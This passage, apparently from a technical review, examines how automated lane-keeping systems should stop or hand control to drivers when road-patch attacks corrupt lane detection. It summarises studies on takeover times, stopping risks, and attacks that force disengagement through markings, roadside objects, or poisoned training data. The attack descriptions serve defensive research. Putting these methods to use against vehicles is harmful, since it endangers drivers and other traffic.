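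The perfect detection score should be read with caution because the researchers chose the alarm settings that worked best on the same recordings and left out stretches without lane markings. A separate 25 km night drive also produced no misses or false alarms, but a fault that occurs once an hour could easily not appear in a drive that short. The real-vehicle test is limited because Autoware's lane detector could not give distances in meters, so the researchers took the lane lines from the map and the car's true position instead. The test shows that the car can steer to a stop when it has a correct second source, but not that the camera can provide one. The speeds were also far below those of a highway.

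### A road patch against LD3

LD3 relies on lane detection to correct a falsified position, but a road patch falsifies lane detection itself. A lane-keeping system that steers by its camera therefore cannot use the same design unless it has another source to check the camera against.

Before an alarm, a car with LD3 steers only by its map position, so a patch cannot move it. The patch can still trigger a stop by making the lane readings disagree with the map position, which may be all the attacker wants. To test the effect of a patch during the stop, Shen and colleagues averaged the false lane readings from the 2021 road-patch study and added them to their own recordings. The car moved at most 0.08 m off center on average, because the false lane lines showed large deviations and lost most of their weight. The readings came from patches designed for OpenPilot, so the test does not cover a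 patch designed to exploit the weighting.

Such a patch might exploit a weakness in the weighting rule, which favors whichever source places the car closer to the middle, whether or not that source is right. Suppose the car is 0.4 m off center and a patch makes the camera report 0.1 m. In the simple average used above, the correct position would get only a fifth of the weight, and the car would steer as if it were 0.16 m off center. This would not push the car out of its lane, but it would weaken the correction of an existing error.

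An attacker who falsifies both sources in the same direction could avoid the alarm. Shen and colleagues accept this limitation but consider such an attack hard in practice, because FusionRipper's success depends on moments the attacker cannot predict, while a patch has to be in place beforehand.

For camera-based lane keeping, the roles would be reversed, because the camera is the sensor in doubt and a map position, lidar or radar has to guide the stop. If that source is reliable, there is no reason to average it with a lane estimate the system has already rejected. A weighted average makes sense when two sources disagree and the system cannot determine which one is wrong.

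### The traffic behind

Drivers cannot prepare when the car ahead brakes for no visible reason. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, studied this for remotely driven cars that brake to a standstill when they lose their radio link. They used drone recordings of a straight city street with a 50 km/h limit and picked out about 186,000 moments when one vehicle was following another. They then simulated what would happen if the vehicle in front braked immediately. They modelled the following driver in two ways, with a fixed reaction delay and braking of up to 3.41 m/s².

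| Following driver's reaction time | Collisions, front car braking at 3.41 m/s² | Collisions, front car braking at 1.71 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

These percentages are not crash rates for real traffic, because many of the moments come from the same pairs of vehicles a fraction of a second apart, and the simulation leaves out automatic emergency braking in the following car and covers only cases in which someone is following. The comparison between the columns is more useful, and simple arithmetic explains most of the difference. If both cars travel at 50 km/h and brake equally hard, a following driver with a 2 s reaction time needs a gap of 28 m. If the front car brakes half as hard, 7 m is enough.

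With gentler braking, however, the system must steer for longer. At 2 m/s², a stop from 30 m/s takes 15 s and 225 m, which is more than the 211 m a hold covers even on a straight road. A system without a second source therefore has to brake harder than is good for the traffic behind, which is another reason to have one.

Once the car has stopped, the danger depends on where it is. Some motorways in England have no permanent hard shoulder, so a broken-down car often has to stop in a live lane. National Highways' *Smart motorways third year progress report*, based on data from 2017 to 2021, found a higher risk of collisions with stopped vehicles on these roads. The regulator, the ORR, found no errors in the calculations. But the progress report also found that these motorways were safer overall than conventional ones in terms of deaths and serious injuries. Collisions with stopped vehicles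 made up only 4% of all collisions on England's main road network, according to National Highways' *The safety of smart motorways*.

That 4% reflects how rarely cars stop in live lanes, and it would rise if lane-keeping systems often stopped there. England also has detectors that find stopped vehicles and switch on warning signs. National Highways' *BBC Panorama on smart motorway technology* reports that they detect more than 2,000 vehicles a month in live lanes and that traffic officers arrive within ten minutes on average. In a lane carrying 1,000 vehicles an hour, about 170 would have to stop or change lanes during those ten minutes.

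Stopping is less dangerous on city streets because traffic is slower, but a stopped car can still do harm without a collision. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of automated vehicles that stopped in bad places. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in one San Francisco neighborhood and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin in 2026, a car reportedly obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to a fatal shooting. The reports show what can go wrong, but nobody has counted how often such stops end harmlessly.

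These risks are lower if a stopped car gets moving again quickly. According to Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, ISO's 2024 standard requires a human to be involved before the car resumes its trip. In a driverless car, that could be a remote operator who looks at the camera image. Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, attribute 157 of 2,629 disengagements in California between December 2020 and November 2021 to lane detection, and class such cases as solvable by remote help. A person would often recognize a road patch that fools a lane detector, though not necessarily one that looks like an ordinary repair.

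### Braking early or continuing slowly

The main argument for braking early is that the car quickly runs out of trusted road. At 30 m/s, each second of waiting uses up 30 m, and a car that waits too long can no longer stop within its lane. Braking early also reduces the speed of any crash that follows and gives the attacker less time in an attack like FusionRipper.

Traffic behind needs less distance to react if the car continues slowly than if it stops. A driver approaching at 30 m/s, with a 2 s reaction time and braking at 4 m/s², needs a gap of 172.5 m to avoid hitting a stationary car but only 58 m to avoid hitting one doing 15 m/s. Continuing slowly also leaves time for the driver to respond or for the camera to pass the patch, and either may make a stop unnecessary.

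A system can combine the two by slowing down at once and stopping later. On a straight road, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 30 to 15 m/s, holds that speed until 10 s have passed and then stops travels 84 + 94 + 28 = 206 m. This would just fit within the 211 m of a hold and respect the ten-second wait that Regulation 157 generally requires. But the stored image could be at most about 0.15 s old, and a gyroscope error of 0.1° per second would add 1.9 m of drift, so in practice the plan also needs a second source of lane position.

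If the system has such a source, there is a strong case for continuing slowly, at least until the car reaches a safer place to stop. Otherwise, it should brake early, and no later than when the remaining trusted distance equals the stopping distance. It should brake no harder than that distance requires, because of the traffic behind. At Level 2, strong automatic braking can also interfere with the driver's steering.

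Neither choice works on a fast road with bends the system cannot foresee, because the stopping distance is longer than the hold. Kröger and Brettin suggest that an automated car should not drive where its minimal-risk maneuver would end in an unacceptable position, even if it can handle the driving. For lane keeping, a simple version of this rule would be a speed limit. On a highway where unforeseen curves may have a radius of 900 m, a system without a second source would have to stay below about 14 m/s (50 km/h) to be sure of stopping in its lane using an image half a second old. Few buyers would accept that limit on a highway, so a system meant for highway speeds needs the second source from the start.

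## Handing control to the driver

If the driver takes over in time, the system doesn't have to stop the car in traffic. The time budget has to cover the driver's first movement of the wheel, understanding the situation, and bringing the car back on course.

### How long drivers take

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how drivers resume control from an automated car. Researchers generally end the takeover time at the driver's first deliberate input, defined as turning the wheel more than 2° or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%.

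The broadest figures in the review come from Zhang, De Winter and colleagues, who in 2019 collected the average takeover times from 520 test conditions in 129 studies. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s, with a mean of 2.72 s. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Du and colleagues, 2021) used the same data but excluded the 19.79 s average as an outlier, because the next highest was 8.7 s. Of the remaining 519 averages, 71% were at most 3 s and 94% were at most 5 s.

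Averages hide the slowest drivers, who determine how long the system has to keep steering. Most drivers respond within a few seconds, but some take much longer. In one of the reviewed experiments, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 s on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 s. If their times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for skewed data, its parameters are

*σ* = √ln(1 + (1.84/4.33)²) = 0.41 and *μ* = ln 4.33 − *σ*²/2 = 1.38.

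Then 5% of such drivers need more than e^(*μ* + 1.645*σ*) = 7.8 s, and 1% need more than 10.3 s.

Takeover times vary even more when the request is not urgent. In simulator runs by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 s to resume control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Their paper, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, notes that earlier research had focused on urgent requests. Some of the longest times probably came from drivers who saw no reason to hurry.

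Takeover times in real cars can be much shorter. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 s across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The drivers were probably test drivers who were already watching the road, so this average is a poor guide to how quickly a Level 3 driver who has been watching a film would take over.

The next table uses two experiments from the review. The first two rows describe young drivers, and the last two describe drivers watching a video.

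| What varied | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Light, medium or heavy traffic | 2.58 s, 3.32 s, 3.52 s |
| Light traffic, without or with a phone conversation | 2.58 s, 2.76 s |
| Visual signal, sound or vibration alone | 2.42 s, 2.23 s, 2.18 s |
| Visual signal with sound, or with vibration | 1.97 s, 1.88 s |

Traffic slowed takeovers more than conversation did. Drivers responded up to about half a second faster to combined signals than to single ones, but this gain is small compared with the differences between drivers, whose times had standard deviations of around 1 s. Holding a device also lengthens takeover time, since the driver has to put it down first.

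Urgency had the largest effect in the prediction model that Ayoub and colleagues trained on the 519 averages. High urgency reduced the predicted takeover time by almost 1 s, and low urgency increased it by almost 1.5 s. They also cite an experiment in which drivers responded more slowly when they only had to stay in their lane than when they had to change lanes, probably because the road gave them fewer cues. A takeover request after a road patch is likely to have the same problem, because the driver looks up and sees an ordinary road with nothing to avoid.

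### Why a first input is not regained control

A driver can respond before the car reaches the lane line and still cross it, because the sideways drift takes time to stop. If an error accelerates the car sideways at 1 m/s² for 1 s and the driver then corrects at 2 m/s², the car moves 0.75 m before the drift stops, slightly more than the highway margin.

The driver also has to work out what is wrong. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* defines stabilization as the phase in which the driver resolves the situation behind the request and settles back into manual driving. In one study it describes, some drivers pressed the brake but did nothing else to prevent a collision. Other researchers found stabilization almost impossible in some situations and recommended that the car stop automatically instead of asking the driver to take over. A request in a bend, with barely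 a second of trusted lane left, could easily be such a situation.

Hands on the wheel are an even weaker sign of control. Liang and colleagues report that drivers take about the same time to get physically ready across scenarios, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. A system that stops steering as soon as it senses a hand may therefore stop before the driver knows where to steer.

A short takeover time can be a bad sign, because drivers under time pressure respond sooner but also tend to overreact. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues that the review cites, drivers responded after an average of 2.10 s with a 5 s budget and 2.89 s with a 7 s budget. Gold and colleagues found that drivers had a poor grasp of the situation even with 7 s, a budget that many later experiments adopted.

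### How long the time budget should be

Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget grows, first improving and then worsening. With too little time, drivers overreact or even crash. With more, they can look around, choose a response and carry it out smoothly. Beyond some point, extra time adds little because drivers have already done everything necessary. They may then take the request for a false alarm and return to their phone or film.

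Nobody has measured the whole curve, and the position of its peak is uncertain. The reviewed studies recommend fixed budgets of 5 to 15 s, but in one of them older drivers preferred 45 s over 15 s. The "outcome" in the proposed curve combines safety with comfort and efficiency, and Liang and colleagues expect safety to stay high after the peak. For a car that has lost its lane, a budget that is somewhat too long is therefore a much smaller mistake than one that is too short.

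One proposal is to adapt the time budget to the driver by adding the system's predicted takeover time to a buffer for what comes after the driver's first input. In the experiments that reported both a recommended budget and a takeover time, the buffer averaged 6.00 s and the takeover time 2.65 s.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) examined the buffer in a driving simulator with 57 drivers. The automated car traveled at 100 km/h toward a crash scene blocking its lane. Seven seconds before the car would reach the scene, the system beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!", and the driver had to change lanes to get past. Each driver did this nine times, with three traffic densities and three levels of a memory task.

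All the drivers avoided a collision. Heavier traffic led to harder braking, sharper steering and less satisfied drivers. The memory task made drivers feel less safe and brought them closer to a collision, but it did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered. Results were best when 5 to 6 s remained after the driver's first input.

The drivers also stated how much more or less time they would have liked. From their answers, Liang and colleagues derived a rule for the time budget *B*, given a predicted takeover time *T*:

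- *B* = *T* + 6.35 s if *T* is at most 3 s
- *B* = *T* + 5.30 s if *T* is more than 3 s

A driver with a predicted time of 2 s would get 8.35 s, and one with 5 s would get 10.30 s. The rule has an awkward jump, giving 9.35 s for a prediction of 3.0 s but only 8.40 s for 3.1 s. A straight line fitted to the same preferences, *B* = 0.86*T* + 6.14 s, avoids this jump and seems the better choice for a real system.

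The experiment does not show that a longer budget causes better driving, because the budget was always 7 s. A buffer of 5 to 6 s means that the driver responded within 1 to 2 s, and such drivers may have done better because they were more alert. The rule matched drivers' preferences better than a fixed 7 s budget, with a 13% lower average error, but that comparison appears to use the same answers from which the rule was derived. Nobody has yet driven with the adaptive budget, which Liang and colleagues intend mainly for non-urgent situations.

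A system can use a map to request a takeover earlier before a highway exit if the driver seems slow, but it cannot predict when it will have to abstain. When it abstains, it can give the driver more time only by steering for longer or by slowing down. At 30 m/s, the car travels 251 m even in the 8.35 s budgeted for a quick driver, which is more than the 211 m that a hold covers on a straight highway.

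Gentle braking can make up the difference on a straight road. If the car slows at 2 m/s² from 30 m/s, the time *t* it takes to travel 211 m follows from

30*t* − *t*² = 211,

which gives 11.3 s instead of 7.0 s, leaving out gyroscope error. In the unforeseen curve of 2,000 m radius, where the hold covers 48 m, the same braking extends the budget only from 1.6 to 1.7 s. No driver who has been looking away can take over in that time, so the second source of lane position that a stop from highway speed requires is also necessary for a useful takeover request.

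### Level 2 drivers may get no request

Unlike a Level 3 driver, a Level 2 driver cannot wait for a takeover request, because the system may give no warning. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) calls this a silent failure, in which the system misperceives the road and so nothing triggers a request. An undetected road patch has this effect. The paper cites research in which drivers busy with something else responded more slowly to silent lane-keeping failures and left their lane more often.

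Production cars also sometimes fail to warn drivers. Yang and colleagues studied recordings of difficult driving and found 48 seconds per hour in which the system failed to warn while the driver was letting it steer. The car's position in the lane varied much more after those seconds than after comparable seconds without such a failure.

Attentive drivers can correct a sudden drift quickly, even with their hands off the wheel. *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, by Witt, Raisch and colleagues at BMW, describes tests on public highways near Phoenix. A safety driver in the passenger seat secretly made the car drift toward the shoulder twice, first with an urgent takeover request and later without warning. The 18 drivers whose videos were available began to respond between 0.417 and 1.435 s after the drift started. They responded faster with the warning, even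 though that drift came first and they had no practice. None lost control, but several crossed the line with one wheel, and some steered so sharply that the safety driver had to help steady the car.

These times are a best case. The safety driver triggered a drift only when the driver was attentive and no other vehicle was close. Even so, the slowest response would have been too late for many errors. If a driver needs 1.435 s and can then accelerate the car back as strongly as the error pushed it away, the car stays inside a highway lane only if the unwanted acceleration is below

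0.735 / 1.435² = 0.36 m/s².

The limit for a local road is 0.14 m/s². On a highway, an error of 1 m/s² leaves the driver 0.86 s to respond, and only some of the drivers would have responded in time.

Some cars issue their requests too late even for such drivers. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two cars in situations where lane keeping reached its limits. One car issued its request an average of 0.56 s before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 s. The fastest driver in the BMW test would have had at most 0.14 s left to stop the drift.

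Drivers who keep their hands on the wheel do not always respond well to a hazard. Wiggerich's *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments* describes a test-track experiment at BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute. Drivers followed another car at up to 60 km/h for about half an hour, until the lead car swerved and revealed a stationary target. Three of the 20 drivers using Tesla's Autopilot with their hands on the wheel hit the target, compared with none of the 19 who drove the same model manually. A difference of three crashes could be due to chance, but half of the Autopilot drivers came within a second of a collision, while none of the manual drivers did.

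These drivers faced an obstacle, so the result doesn't transfer directly to steering errors. A driver can feel a car drift, whereas a car about to hit an obstacle may behave normally until the last moment. The drivers were also new to the system. Still, the experiment suggests that drivers wait to see whether the system will act, and a driver who waits for a lane-keeping system to correct itself can lose most of the available second.

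Car makers can keep Level 2 drivers ready by monitoring their gaze or by using cooperative steering, in which the driver steers along with the system. fka's *Level 2 hands-off* (2023), based on road tests and simulator experiments, concludes that hands-free driving does not lengthen response times if the car makes sure the driver watches the road. The German car industry association commissioned the work, so independent confirmation would be useful. IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers, argues that drivers who are already steering are likely to intervene sooner. Cooperative steering also helps against a road patch, because the driver's hands already oppose a false movement of the wheel.

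### What happens in ordinary takeovers

Most takeovers at Level 2 begin without a request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, November 2026) presents the largest public collection of Level 2 takeovers, containing 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each recording covers the 10 s before and the 10 s after the assistance switched off. About two-thirds of the recordings involve a manufacturer's own system, and the rest involve OpenPilot.

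Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers for turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights, which left 6,206 during ordinary lane keeping or car following. Drivers who braked or steered began before disengagement in 65.6% of cases. This is limited evidence of foresight, because the median driver acted only 0.08 s before disengagement and braking normally switches the system off. In many cases, the driver's input probably caused the disengagement.

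Wang and Zhou used the recordings to calculate the time to collision, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is shrinking. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the one ahead at disengagement. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before.

This can happen even when the driver responds well. Take a car that is 40 m behind another and closing at 5 m/s, so that its time to collision is 8 s. A relative deceleration *b* makes that time increase only if

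*b* > (closing speed)² / gap = 5² / 40 = 0.63 m/s².

Until the driver brakes that hard, the time to collision keeps falling. When drivers braked, the average over all takeovers reached its lowest point about 1.2 s after disengagement. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the closing conflicts took more than 2.1 s to resolve and about a quarter took more than 5 s.

These figures concern the distance to the car ahead, not steering. They do not show that the takeover made things worse, since drivers often take over because a conflict is developing, and nobody knows what would have happened if the system had continued. The figures support keeping collision protection active after the driver takes over, including after an abstention, when the driver may be concentrating on the lane.

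The collection contains little about steering. After disengagement, drivers usually braked briefly but kept correcting their steering for several seconds. In a separate review of 749 critical takeovers, 16.3% involved a sharp bend and 7.7% poorly visible lane lines, compared with 43.1% in which the car was rapidly approaching another. The main causes of takeovers on real roads therefore differ from the lane failures that would lead to abstention.

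### Simulated drivers and emergency braking

Chen and colleagues found in OpenPilot simulations that the driver prevented 77.5% of steering accidents with a reaction time of 1.0 s, but only 40% with a reaction time of 3.5 s. They also tested how the driver and an automatic emergency brake work together.

The driver followed fixed rules. If a lane-departure warning sounded or the car came within 0.5 m of a lane line, the driver steered back to the middle of the lane after the set delay. The driver braked hard in response to a collision warning, a sudden acceleration or an unsafe distance to the car ahead.

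In another set of runs, a mixed attack falsified both the steering and the measured distance to the car ahead. The table shows the share of accidents prevented when the driver takes 2.5 s to react, with about 120 runs per entry. "Command limits" are a software check that restricts acceleration to 2 m/s² and braking to 3.5 m/s².

| Active safeguards | Steering falsified | Steering and distance falsified |
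|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and command limits | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Driver, limits and emergency brake using falsified data | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| Driver, limits and emergency brake with its own sensor | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| Emergency brake with its own sensor, no driver | 40.8% | 41.7% |

The driver alone did better against the mixed attack than against false steering, probably because the false distance made the car approach the one ahead in a way that the driver noticed. The driver braked in 64% of the mixed runs but in only 30% of the false-steering runs, and braking early may slow the car enough to keep it in its lane. The emergency brake similarly prevented lane departures by stopping the car when it came too close to the one ahead. Neither effect would help on an empty road.

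Against the mixed attack, the driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents. When the emergency brake was also active and had priority, the share fell to between 50% and 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the brake overriding the driver, but their figures suggest a different cause. With the driver and the command limits but no emergency brake, the share was 38.3%, and adding the brake raised it. The limits may have weakened the driver's hard braking, although the experiment did not test this. Conflicts between safeguards matter, but these results are not a reason to leave out the emergency brake.

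False steering was much harder to correct on a very slippery road. The driver, the limits and an emergency brake using falsified data together prevented about 46% of accidents, and halving the road's grip barely changed that share. Reducing the grip by 75%, as on ice, lowered it to 18.3%.

The percentages can't predict how often real drivers would survive a road patch. The attack was an inserted error, not a printed patch, and the simulated driver never looked away and always noticed the warning and chose the right response. The attack also changed only the curvature and left the lane lines correct, so the lane-departure warning still had good data, unlike in the Camry test. A real driver might therefore start reacting later than the simulated one, even with the same reaction time.

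### What the request should say and when it should come

The request should tell the driver to steer, because the road may give no clue that steering is needed. A message such as "Steer now: lane not detected" gives both the task and the reason, whereas "Please take over" could lead a driver to brake and wait. The message should come with a sound and a vibration, since both work for a driver who is looking elsewhere. The wording needs testing with ordinary drivers, because fka found that people who misunderstand a signal may fail to intervene successfully.

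The display should also stop showing the rejected lane lines, because a driver who sees a neatly drawn lane may trust it more than the road. *From Awareness to Intent* cites research in which drivers responded better to silent failures when the car projected its planned path onto the windshield, presumably because they could see that the path was wrong. During a hold, the same display could show the planned path so that the driver can judge whether to follow it or correct it.

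At Level 2, the system should request a takeover as soon as it abstains, because it has no time for the slow escalation that suits an inattentive driver. The car in the BMW test first asked such a driver to pay attention, made an urgent takeover request 4 s later and began to stop after another 4 s. Most holds in a bend would have run out by then. A hands-free system could ask drivers to put their hands on the wheel earlier, while the evidence against the lane estimate is still too weak for abstention. They would then not have to reach for the wheel at takeover, but they would learn to ignore these requests if needless ones were frequent.

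At Level 3, the request should also come immediately, and the system should be able to steer for longer than the legal minimum of ten seconds. The slowest 5% of the older drivers who had been reading need more than 7.8 s to make their first input. Adding the preferred buffer of 5.3 s gives about 13 s, or 390 m at a constant 30 m/s. A minimal-risk maneuver can begin sooner if the trusted distance is running out, but the driver should still be able to take over while the car is stopping.

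While it waits for the driver to take over, the system should slow down gently and increase the gap to the car ahead. Both give the driver more time, and the larger gap offers some protection in the seconds after the takeover, when many drivers are still working out what is happening around them. The emergency brake should stay active throughout, using a sensor that the road patch cannot affect, and it should not prevent the driver from steering.

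The system should then hand over the steering gradually. If the driver steers firmly, the system has to give way at once, because the driver may have seen that the car's path is wrong. If the driver only touches the wheel, the system should keep steering until the driver is watching the road and has kept the car in its lane for a second or two. Witt and colleagues mention that BMW's production system reduces its steering force slowly for stability. After an abstention, the remaining force must follow the hold or another trusted source. If it followed the rejected lane estimate, the car would keep pulling toward the false lane while the driver tried to steer away.

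## When an attacker wants the system to disengage

A takeover request protects the driver from a false lane estimate, but it also gives an attacker a new goal. An attacker who cannot make a car leave its lane may still be able to make the lane-keeping system disengage. This interrupts the driver and, if the driver doesn't respond, can leave the car stopped in traffic.

### Why an alarm is easier to cause than a steering error

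A road patch can steer a car out of its lane only if it keeps pushing the lane estimate in the same direction as the view changes. In the 2021 experiments on OpenPilot, successful patches needed about 0.9 s on average. A marking can cause an alarm just by disturbing the estimate in any direction for as long as the persistence rule requires. If the rule is three bad frames in a row at 20 frames a second, the alarm comes 0.1 s after the first bad frame.

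Even when a defense prevents an attacker from making the system steer wrongly, the attacker can still make it abstain. With Demasked Smoothing, a patch of the permitted size can never outvote the unaffected copies of the image, but changing a pixel's label in a single copy is enough to remove that pixel's certificate.

Certified detection guarantees an alarm, but it doesn't limit how often the alarm goes off or ensure that the car can keep steering afterward. An attacker who wants to trigger the alarm therefore succeeds whenever the attack is detected. If a system had abstained whenever the 2021 lane check raised an alarm, 98% of the road patches tested would have made it abstain. Unwavering certification would prevent this, but CrossCert achieved it only for image classifiers.

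Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, analyzed abstention as a target in its own right. They describe the average quality *U* of a system that abstains in a share *a* of cases as

*U* = (1 − *a*)*M* + *aF*,

where *M* is the quality of the main network and *F* that of the fallback. On ordinary roads *a* is small, so a poor fallback barely lowers the average. At a marking that makes every passing car abstain, *a* is 1 and only the fallback counts.

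Lorenz and his co-authors sort fallbacks by what they sacrifice. Some keep producing output, but of lower quality. A hold, for example, steers by an old lane estimate. Others preserve quality but interrupt the service, as a stop does, or use up a scarce resource such as human attention. A person takes seconds or longer to make a decision that a network makes in milliseconds.

Their experiments show how large the effect can be when an attacker can tamper with training. The researchers trained networks that recognize handwritten digits and traffic signs so that a small mark in the image later made certification fail. Altered examples amounting to 1% of the training data reduced the share of certified images by up to 95 percentage points. These results do not show that a road marking alone could do the same to an untampered network.

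### Driving software that stops for objects beside the lane

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for situations in which driverless cars stop or abandon a maneuver although the road is clear. The attacker in their study could only add ordinary things to the scene, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians or another car. The researchers gave the software the correct position and size of every object, so any needless stop came from the planning software, which decides whether to continue, stop or change lanes.

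They built a testing tool called PlanFuzz, which works as follows:

1. The researchers state a rule for each driving situation. For example, if all stationary objects are outside the lane, the car should keep driving.
2. The tool adds random objects to a recorded scene and moves any that violate the rule's conditions, such as a box that juts into the lane.
3. It runs the planning software and measures how close the calculations inside the program came to a decision to stop.
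4. It keeps the scenes that came closest, varies them and tries again, until the car stops needlessly or the search no longer makes progress.

The team tested two versions of Baidu Apollo and one of Autoware, both open-source driving systems, starting from 40 simulated drives in eight kinds of situation. PlanFuzz found nine flaws. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could keep it from making a necessary lane change, and one could cause an emergency stop. From suitable starting scenes, PlanFuzz found a flaw in 46 seconds on average, while a general-purpose testing tool found none in 24 hours.

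One flaw in Apollo shows how caution can become a weakness. The software kept 0.4 m away from every stationary object, including objects outside the lane. With objects right beside both edges of a 2.7 m lane, the width it considered usable was

2.7 m − 2 × 0.4 m = 1.9 m,

which is less than the 2.11 m it assumed for the car. It therefore treated an empty lane as blocked. Autoware had a similar flaw with a larger safety distance. In simulation, its car stopped about 10 m before two boxes beside the road and was still there half an hour later. The researchers also drove a real car by hand past two objects beside a marked lane and fed the sensor recordings to Autoware, which decided to stop in every frame.

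Only one of the nine flaws looked like a programming error. The other eight came from overly cautious limits or rules, which are hard to fix because a smaller safety distance could cause collisions. Wan and colleagues suggest varying that distance with the car's speed. Abstention involves the same trade-off, because a system that tolerates less error in its lane estimate is harder for an attacker to steer off course but easier to force to disengage.

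Qi Alfred Chen, one of the researchers, told the university writer Brian Bell that vehicles also can't distinguish an object left by accident from one placed on purpose. Human help does not always resolve a needless stop quickly. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck at traffic cones that were not blocking the road. It called remote operators twice, but their help made matters worse, and a road crew had to come.

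### Denying service to a whole fleet

An attacker can cause more disruption by choosing locations that many cars have to pass. *A game-theoretic analysis of DoS attacks on driverless vehicles* (Shah and Nagaraja, 2019) models denial-of-service (DoS) attacks as a zero-sum game between driverless delivery cars and attackers who disable their sensors at the roadside. In each round, the attackers choose which stretches of road to occupy, and the delivery cars then choose how to plan their routes. Every ambush delays a car by ten minutes, the assumed time for a recovery vehicle to tow it away.

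Shah and Nagaraja used real courier records from 2007 and 30 attackers for London. When the cars took the shortest routes and the attackers occupied the roads that most of those routes shared, 70% of deliveries were late, but none were late when the cars partly randomized their routes. The attackers could then move to the few roads linking otherwise separate parts of the city, which the randomized routes also needed. Neither side could then do better by changing its strategy alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

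Even with random routes, 10 to 30 attackers could delay at least 20% to 50% of deliveries in many of the ten cities with reported results. With shortest routes, late deliveries approached 80% to 100% in most cities but 60% in Chicago, because its street grid offers more alternatives.

The percentages do not carry over directly to road markings. The model assumes that every ambush works and disables the car until someone tows it, whereas a driver who takes over from a lane-keeping system may lose no time. It also leaves out congestion, which would add to the delays. On the other hand, a marking keeps working after the attacker has left. The finding that a few heavily used roads matter far more than the rest probably does carry over, so road authorities should inspect those roads first.

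Neither these studies nor the road-patch experiments described earlier measured how often a road patch forces a lane-keeping system to disengage. In the road-patch simulations, however, patches designed to steer the car also lowered OpenPilot's confidence before the car reached them. A system that abstained at low confidence would probably have disengaged.

### How drivers respond to false and repeated requests

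A driver who takes over because of a road patch usually sees an ordinary road, so the correct alarm looks false. If this happens often, the driver may stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf phenomenon. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces it to the practice of setting alarm thresholds very low so that no critical event goes unnoticed. Most alarms are then false, so operators lose trust and respond more slowly or not at all.

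In driving experiments, false takeover requests have reduced drivers' trust surprisingly little. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues, 2022) analyzed simulator drives by 59 students. Each drive had eight events that called for a takeover or appeared to. For one group, four of the eight requests were false. For another, the system missed four of the eight hazards and gave no request. On a scale from 0 to 10, average trust was 7.97 with no errors, 7.70 with false requests and 5.60 with missed hazards. Only the drop after missed hazards was statistically significant. The researchers had told participants that false alarms could occur, which probably softened their effect.

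Response times showed a similar pattern. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, had 60 people complete six 18-minute simulated drives. Each drive contained 15 events, of which the system misjudged one, three or six. The errors were false requests in half the drives and missed hazards in the other half. Drivers responded to the next event 0.41 s more slowly after a missed hazard and 0.14 s faster after a false request, though the 0.14 s difference could easily be due to chance. Trust recovered somewhat when the system was right again, but after several errors it did not return to the level of the most reliable drives.

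A false request can even make drivers more attentive for a while. DEKRA (2024), a German vehicle-testing company, ran a test-track study with the Technical University of Dresden. The 49 participants believed the car was driving itself, but a safety driver was secretly controlling it with a joystick. Some participants received a takeover request for no apparent reason, and others received one with a "sensor malfunction" message. Those who received the unexplained request then spent about 44% of their time watching the road and the controls, up from 35% before it. Their trust did not fall significantly more than the other group's.

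Despite this extra attention, nobody took over in time when the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without warning a few minutes later. Six participants responded slightly late but kept the car from leaving its lane completely, while 40 responded too late or not at all. When there was a clear request, participants took 5.1 s on average to get their hands on the wheel, and DEKRA adds that four people never tried to take over.

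Wrong information around a takeover request may do more harm than the occasional false request. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) describes a simulator study with 30 people in which a small robot announced takeovers and commented on the situation. Drivers took over after 1.54 s on average when everything the robot told them was accurate, and after 2.45 s when a third of it was wrong. The researchers suggest that drivers first checked the road for themselves. At 30 m/s, a car travels 27 m in the extra 0.9 s, more than half the distance that a hold covers in an unforeseen curve of 2,000 m radius. Drivers who look up after a "lane not detected" message and see clear lane lines may hesitate in the same way.

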